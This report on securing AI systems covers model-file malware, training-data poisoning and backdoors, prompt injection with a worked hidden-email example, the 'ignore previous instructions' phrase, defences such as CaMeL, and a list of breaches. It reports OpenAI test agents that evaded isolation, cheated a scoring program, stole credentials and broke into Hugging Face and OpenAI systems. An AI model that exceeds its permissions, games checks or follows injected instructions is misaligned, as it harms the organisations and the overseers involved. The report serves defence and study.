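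SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, with no instruction for calling a function. Even so, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (2026) reports 9.3 per cent, but it covers only recently created repositories, so the two figures don't show how fast pickle is disappearing.

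PyTorch, the most popular software for developing models, now opens pickle files by default with a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4 per cent had at least one model that this loader rejected. People who want to use such a model have to turn the protection off. Kellas and colleagues also wrote a loader that works out which functions each software library needs. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and opened 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

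A format that stores only data can still be dangerous if the program that reads it has a flaw. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, including some in the "safe mode" of the popular library Keras (*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025).

### What scans of public models have found

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for malicious code, partly with tools from security companies. One of these companies, Protect AI, had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Most such warnings are probably false alarms. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, analysed the models that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe because of their pickle files and concluded that over 96 per cent of the warnings were wrong. It also found dangerous models that the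 existing scanners had missed.

Stricter searches find far fewer suspicious models. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scan of 77,974 models that flagged 23, or about one in 3,400.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a search of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The search found five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular for running language models at home. Two contained a Windows program, hidden after the weights, for controlling the victim's computer. Their uploader later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. The other three used hidden instructions to try to make AI agents download and run a script. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but a download doesn't show that the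 attack worked, so "victims" in the title is an exaggeration.

Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, another download site, and identified it by matching its SHA-256 hash to the one Düzgün had published. Hashes are good at finding exact copies of a known bad file, but the attacker can defeat this check by changing one byte and uploading the file again.

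### When the signed version is already bad

CoSAI says that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training. Google (2025) adds that users can trust a signed model only if nobody compromised the computers that trained it.

Attackers have already distributed malicious versions of ordinary software with valid signatures. In December 2024 they compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. According to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), the first malicious versions came from the project's own release system, with valid signed statements of where they came from. The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen credential, and those had no such statements. The signatures didn't stop the attack, but they helped investigators work out how the attackers had published each version.

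A model is also hard to check, because nobody can read its weights line by line to see what it will do. An attacker could corrupt it by planting examples in its training data, without accessing the developer's computers.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Attackers often poison training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

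Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

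Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, even though the 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training data.

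Smaller experiments suggest that the pattern isn't limited to attacks that make a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

The main experiment tested one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's best, and it didn't include the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so it doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a leading chatbot act against its users. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Still, writing 250 documents takes little effort, so a developer can't rely on the size of its dataset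 for protection.

### What hashes can do for web data

Some web datasets are lists of addresses, and each developer must download the pages themselves. If a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put poisoned text there. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by recording a hash of each page when collecting it. Developers can then leave out any page whose hash doesn't match.

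The check also rejects harmless changes. A corrected spelling mistake or a new advertisement changes the hash just as poisoning does, so a developer who discards every mismatch loses some good data. The publisher can avoid this by distributing its original copies with the hashes, if copyright allows.

Neither method helps if the page was already poisoned when the publisher collected it. Nesbitt (2026) makes the same point about software in *Signing is for the bad days*, writing that a hash shows that the bytes haven't changed, but not whether they "were ever the right bytes". The attacker only has to publish the 250 documents before the collection starts. A developer that collects its own pages has no earlier hash to compare them with.

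If someone later discovers that a page in the training data was poisoned, the developer can use signed records of which data went into each model to work out which models it needs to examine or retrain.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing a model for backdoors is not a reliable substitute for checking its records. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even very good tests can miss a backdoor.

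They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one decides whether to approve loans. The dishonest company creates a pair of signature keys and builds the public one into the model. It treats each application as a main part m and a few insignificant digits d, such as the last digits of the amounts. The finished model works like this:

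- If d is a valid signature of m, approve the loan.
- Otherwise, give the honest model's answer.

A neural network can perform the signature check as part of its ordinary arithmetic. The company can then sell applicants the digits that trigger the backdoor. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one that triggers the backdoor. Even after seeing several doctored applications, the bank can't make another.

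This construction works for any classifier, but the proof covers only testers who send inputs and look at the answers. Someone who examines the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that hides the backdoor even from a tester with the weights and the training data. The dishonest company runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and cheats only by hiding a pattern in the initial random numbers. Detecting that pattern without a secret key would mean solving a lattice problem from the same broad family as those that protect ML-KEM.

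A backdoor is "undetectable" if no test can find it in a practical amount of time. The stronger proof applies to a particular method of training simple classifiers, and a similar result covers networks with a single hidden layer. Neither result shows that anyone can plant an undetectable backdoor in today's language models, which have dozens of layers and a different structure. Both constructions need a dishonest trainer and rest on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard.

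An attacker who can only plant documents on the web is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the model learns the attacker's secret rule only from labels that mark which training examples are triggers. If a model can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can train another model to learn it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, either both the attacker and the defender succeeded or both failed.

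However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and there may be none to collect until someone uses the backdoor. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the secret directly into the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could add random noise to each application, which would spoil the signature in the insignificant digits, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. It could also demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the training procedure with properly random numbers, though producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Continuing to train the model on clean data may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

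### Weights that change after the check

A model can pass its signature and hash checks and still change once it is in memory. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, where the flipped bits reduced the accuracy of some models by up to 80 per cent.

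One flipped bit can do so much damage because it can change the scale of a weight. In a common 16-bit format, the weight 0.5 is stored as 0 01110 0000000000, where the middle group of bits sets the scale. Flipping the first bit of that group gives 0 11110 0000000000, which is 32,768. A weight that large can have more effect than thousands of normal weights combined.

The files on the disk remain correct, so checking their signature again would not detect the flipped bits in memory. An operator could periodically hash the weights in memory, or use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits and can repair most single flips. The attacker also needs to run a program on the same GPU, which a company can prevent by not sharing its GPUs with strangers. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to them.

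## Why do encryption and input checks not stop prompt injection?

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it. The attacker does not need to steal the model's weights, poison its training data or break any encryption. Encryption does not prevent the attack, because the instruction still reaches the model intact, and no input filter can recognise every way of wording such an instruction. Older security practices that limit what the software around the model is allowed to do are more useful.

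### One email that passes every check

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. An agent is a model connected to programs, called tools, that let it read files, send email or take other actions.

Suppose an employee connects such an assistant to a work mailbox and a file store. A stranger's email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the files in the contracts folder to an outside address. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email.

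| Step | Security check | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email arrives | The mail server verifies the sending domain's signature | The stranger really owns that domain |
| The assistant fetches the email | TLS authenticates the mail server and encrypts the connection | Nobody has altered the message on the way |
| The assistant requests the contracts | The file store checks the employee's permissions | The employee may read them |
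| The file store decrypts the contracts | The key management system checks the file store's account | The account may use the master key |
| The assistant emails the contracts | The mail server checks the employee's login | The employee may write to anyone |

The assistant sends the contracts over an encrypted connection, so an eavesdropper can't read them, but the attacker who receives them can. The assistant makes every request with the employee's login, so the checks can't detect that the instruction to send the contracts came from the attacker.

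Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If the attack worked only once in a hundred attempts, about ten recipients would still lose files. By comparison, an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing an AES-GCM authentication tag.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Databases have had a similar problem since the 1990s. Many of them take commands in a language called SQL, and a careless clinic website might build a command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types:

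`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = 'Smith'`

If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of Smith, the command becomes

`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every patient's record. The website could remove quotation marks from the input, but that would garble names like O'Brien, and programmers tend to overlook other cases.

The reliable fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the name, `WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out what the command does. The website supplies the name separately, and the database only compares it with the names it has stored. The attacker's text now causes a harmless search for a patient whose name matches that text.

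The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers not to expect the same fix for language models. David C, one of its technical directors, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model has no separate place for commands. The assistant's software joins the employee's request and the stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them.

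Developers can put markers around the email to label it as data, which makes attacks harder. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns from examples how much weight to give them. Nothing in its computation guarantees that it will treat the text between them as data.

An input filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can word the same instruction in countless other ways. Blocking everything that looks like an instruction would make the assistant useless for email, because ordinary emails are full of instructions. For example, only the sender and context distinguish a manager's "please send me the contracts" from an attack.

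David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model. He advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

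### Attacks on deployed products

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. According to Reddy and Gujral's paper *EchoLeak*, an outsider without a login could steal data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot's classifier for detecting prompt injection did not prevent the attack.

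SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* says Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

Prompt injection is still a problem. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes weaknesses in AI agents from the business-software company Salesforce that exposed customer records through prompt injection.

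### How far training has reduced the risk

David C's argument shows that a model's structure doesn't guarantee a boundary between data and instructions, but not how often a well-trained model will confuse them. A human assistant also reads the boss's requests and strangers' letters with the same eyes, yet rarely follows a stranger's orders. Developers similarly train models to give the user's request priority over anything written in a document.

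Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5.

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to look for prompt injections that work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages worked more often.

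Few published comparisons measure how much protection safeguards outside the model add. VentureBeat reports one from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Not given | VentureBeat |
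| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Not given | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.77 per cent for hidden instructions, but OpenAI used its own tests, so the figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. In the graphical interface, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time with 200. If every attempt had the same 17.8 per cent chance, 20 attempts would be enough to succeed about 98 per cent of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate by about a quarter, which still left more than half of the attacks successful.

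The figures also depend on how researchers count successes. *INFUSE* (2026), a test covering many models, found that 19.6 per cent of attacks on undefended agents succeeded when another language model judged the results, but 15.4 per cent when a fixed rule did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across the models. The participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the whole conversation.

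The competition also gives some support to relying on training, because a model's resistance depended more on its family and how its developer had trained it than on its general ability. But every model in the competition failed at least some of the time. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios, yet its true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

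### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. None withstood strong attacks that adapted to it, although many had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests.

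*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each defence, using two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

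Larger and newer models have the same weakness. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which the injected instruction was to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the hidden text contains an instruction to record health measurements. Harmless instructions show whether a model obeys text that it should treat as data, whereas a model might refuse a dangerous instruction only because it recognised the danger.

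Models that had done well in public tests still followed some of these instructions, and every model's resistance fell as the attacking AI became more capable. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did especially badly, despite scoring well on ordinary capability tests. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the safeguards that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so customers of the full service may be better protected.

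A low attack success rate therefore measures how well a model resists the attackers of its time. AES has lost almost no security in 25 years of public attempts to break it, and no defence that depends on a model's training has a comparable record.

### Controls outside the model

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, reading text that a stranger may have written, and sending information out. The assistant in the example has all three. If it lacked any one of them, the stranger's email could not have made it send out the contracts.

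Least privilege removes one of these abilities when the assistant doesn't need it. David C recommends reducing a model's permissions to those of the person whose text it reads, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once the assistant opened the stranger's email, it would lose access to the contracts folder. It could still summarise the message, but it couldn't look up a customer's contract to answer that customer's email.

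Isolation limits how far an attack can spread. An agent that tests unfamiliar code can run on a temporary machine with no passwords, private files or internet access. A hidden instruction in the code might ruin the test, but the agent would have no valuable data to steal and could not send anything over the internet.

The software can require a person to approve consequential actions, such as payments or emails to new addresses. It should show the actual recipient and file names, because prompt injection might make the model's description of the action inaccurate. Someone who has to approve fifty harmless requests a day may stop reading them, so this control works best when requests are rare.

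Ordinary software can also check the model's answer before releasing it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against more than 20,000 attacks meant to extract planted secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in the application's own code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Software can find a known password fairly easily, but it would have more trouble recognising a contract's terms in a summary.

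Logs can reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. Repeated failed tool calls may be an early sign. David C suggests recording tool use and possibly the model's full inputs and outputs.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the email

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") in 2025, a design that provides the separation between commands and data that the model itself lacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models and on 1970s research into information flow.

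Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise the latest email from a supplier and send the summary to Ana, a colleague. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the email, summarise it, and send the summary to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email.
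3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, called the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a summary, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
4. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks whether the security rules allow Ana to receive it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the contracts, the quarantined model may write something odd in the summary as a result. It can't open the contracts folder, because it has no tools and the program has no step that opens the folder.

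Fixing the plan in advance isn't enough for every request. If the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the address given in an email, the plan is legitimate, but an attacker could have supplied the address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources, such as the employee's request or a stranger's email, and with who may read it.

The interpreter updates the labels as it combines values. If Ana and Ben may read a contract but only Ana may read an email, only Ana may read a summary based on both. When the program tries to send the contract to the stranger's address, the interpreter detects that the stranger isn't a permitted reader and can block the email or ask the employee to approve it.

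### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan and that private data can't go to recipients the rules exclude. These guarantees hold even if the attacker completely controls what the quarantined model writes. They depend on correct rules, correct labels and an interpreter without serious flaws, which programmers can examine line by line. If an administrator marks every contract as readable by anyone, CaMeL will let the assistant send them to anyone.

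The design doesn't ensure that the summary is accurate. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model summarize a fake invoice as genuine, and the employee might pay it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tasks for agents with tools. CaMeL's designers report that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. AgentDojo uses fixed attacks that the best models now resist without such defences, so CaMeL's success there is weaker evidence than it was in 2025. CaMeL's guarantees are the better reason to use it, because they don't depend on which attacks the researchers tried.

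Some requests don't fit the design. If the employee says "do whatever this email asks", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and if they are too strict, the employee will have to keep giving approval. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to groups of agents, predicts that CaMeL will fail at fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code.

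## How have generative AI systems actually been breached?

Most known intruders got in by using a working login, exploiting a flaw in another company's software, or finding data that somebody had left open. By December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an intruder had copied the weights of a leading closed model, although people with permission to hold weights had leaked them.

| Case | What outsiders got | What failed | Role of encryption |
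|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Control over people given copies | Bypassed |
| A Mistral model, 2024 | Compressed weights | Control over a customer's copy | Bypassed |
| DeepSeek's database, January 2025 | Chats and secret keys, open to anyone | No password | Absent |
| DeepSeek's iPhone app, February 2025 | No theft reported | Key built into the app | Weak, and absent for some data |
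| Mercor, an AI contractor, 2026 | Personal data, details of Anthropic's file names | A compromised software tool | Bypassed |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Access control | Bypassed |
| OpenAI's app-signing process, April 2026 | Probably nothing | Misconfiguration, malicious package | Bypassed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Credentials, internal data, private code | Exposed tokens, unknown software flaws | Bypassed |
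| OpenAI's research systems, July 2026 | Administrator control of a cluster | Shared login, unknown flaws, missed warnings | Bypassed |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Pay details, internal messages, customer contacts | Flaws in suppliers' software | Bypassed |

No one had to break a standard cipher such as AES in any of these ten cases. Outside the two DeepSeek cases, a stronger cipher would have made no difference. This fits RAND's list of attack vectors, few of which target cryptography itself.

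### Leaks by people who had a copy

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the model's weights on the message board 4chan. The leak required no attack because Meta had given approved researchers readable files, and Meta could not recall the copies.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed within days that Miqu was a compressed version of one of its older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its own model but can't stop anyone from sharing it.

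A developer can reduce this risk by hosting the model itself or by releasing the key only to hardware that passes attestation. Either measure would have restricted the research that Meta shared LLaMA to support.

### DeepSeek's open database and weak app

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including readable chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, though others may have found it first. Disk encryption would not have helped, because a database returns decrypted records to anyone whose query it accepts.

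The following month NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps, reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted. The app encrypted other data with 3DES, an older cipher that NIST no longer approves for encryption. DeepSeek had also written the key into the app, where anyone who took the program apart could find it, so AES with the same key would have been no safer.

### Attacks through suppliers

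Mercor recruits people to give feedback on AI models' answers. According to Tom's Hardware, attackers broke into the company in 2026 through LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to many AI providers. The stolen data showed how Anthropic arranges its files and names its models. A group used this to guess the online location of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and gained access to it. This let them use the model but did not give them its weights.

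Abraham (2026) reports in *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* that an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a code library. The process had access to the certificate that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT. Anyone who stole the certificate could have used it to make a malicious program look like OpenAI's own.

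OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but it still ended support for older versions of its Mac apps on 8 May. It blamed the incident on a misconfiguration in its own process.

Attackers can also get into a company through its AI suppliers. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that a hacker used a breached AI platform to get into an employee's account at the web-hosting company Vercel, and from there reached the company's systems.

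### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

AI agents, not a human attacker, carried out the best-documented breach. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck searched other companies' systems for answers.

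For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

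In its technical report, OpenAI describes many ordinary security failures. Many test machines shared one login to an internal store of software packages, where the agents left each other messages. The store's software also had flaws that its maker didn't know about. In one case, it accepted a forged access token despite its invalid signature and issued a valid one with administrator rights.

Staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June an alert led them to the message board, but they decided to let the test continue. On 5 July they discovered that the agents had taken control of the store. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' logins. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet.

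On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The agents used these together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and by the next day they were running commands on its servers. They obtained limited internal data, four private code repositories and credentials for its live systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models.

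The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. They stole the package store's key for signing access tokens, which let them create new administrator logins. Later agents decrypted the signing key using material earlier agents had left in a part of the store that required no login. They eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster and access to tokens for the service that held its secrets.

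OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. It has since moved the weights of the models involved to restricted storage and begun changing the keys that protect them. It still considers least privilege, isolation and strong authentication vital, but it wants several independent controls for each purpose.

Outside researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security may not be enough. The models' behaviour also matters. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

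### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and human resources. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic had authorised outside researchers to look for flaws, under published rules.

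Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but says it did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts could be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful attempt.

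The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. It sells AI security tools, so it benefits from a dramatic result, while Anthropic benefits from a modest one.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* that Stamos considered the problem serious and common, and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

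Secrets discussed in meetings can also leak without hacking. In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

### What the surveys count

Wiz, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, examined companies on Forbes's 2025 list of 50 leading private AI firms. It confirmed that 65 per cent of them had leaked keys, tokens or other secrets on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study shows that well-funded developers often publish secrets by accident, as Hugging Face's users did with their tokens. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI companies are more careless than other software companies.

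IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it. Thirteen per cent of the organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI.

The 97 per cent therefore refers to only about 78 organisations. It also doesn't establish that missing controls caused the breaches. It wouldn't be evidence of that if organisations without an AI breach lacked the same controls just as often.

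### Breaches that stay hidden

Public cases overrepresent breaches that are easy to discover. Researchers can find an open database by scanning the internet, and a leaked model becomes public as soon as someone posts it. A government that steals model weights has reason to keep the theft secret, and the owner may not notice because copying the file leaves the original in place.

Even careless intrusions can go unnoticed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real companies during Anthropic's own security tests. Neither Anthropic nor the companies noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* reports that the models used simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. GovTech describes one case in which Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached several hundred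 rows of a company's live data.

Companies also keep some breaches secret. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, and the *New York Times* revealed the breach more than a year later.

Even if the ten cases in the table were a random sample, broken encryption could still account for up to about a quarter of all breaches, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Such attacks are also the least likely to become public, because someone who decrypts recorded traffic never logs in to the victim's systems and so leaves no trace in the logs. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in public-key methods make the lack of known cases less reassuring.

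### Patching and key rotation against faster attackers

AI lets attackers work faster and pursue more targets at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against more than 30 organisations in a campaign disclosed in 2025. AI agents carried out up to 90 per cent of the attack.

This makes installing security updates quickly more valuable. Attackers can find the flaw that an update fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If AI shortens that work from weeks to hours, a company that installs updates once a month will be exposed for most of the month.

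But no patch exists for a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. OpenAI closed one route through its package store in early July, and the agents found another within days. So defenders also need controls that limit what an intruder can do after getting in.

Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys and passwords, limits how long a stolen one works. If a company replaces its access tokens every 90 days, a token that leaks at a random moment stays valid for another 45 days on average. OpenAI's agents needed only about a day to get from the exposed credentials to running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Tokens that expire after an hour would give an attacker 30 minutes on average. A company should also revoke a leaked token immediately instead of waiting for the next rotation.

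The order in which defenders replace credentials also matters. While the agents held the package store's signing key, they could create a new administrator login whenever OpenAI revoked one. Defenders have to change the signing key first, along with anything that can decrypt it, or the intruder can regain access.

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter about such attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports that the signatories think organisations have only months to prepare. They call on every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and to demand better security in the products it buys. Many signatories sell AI or security products, and the letter contains no commitments, deadlines or specific investments.

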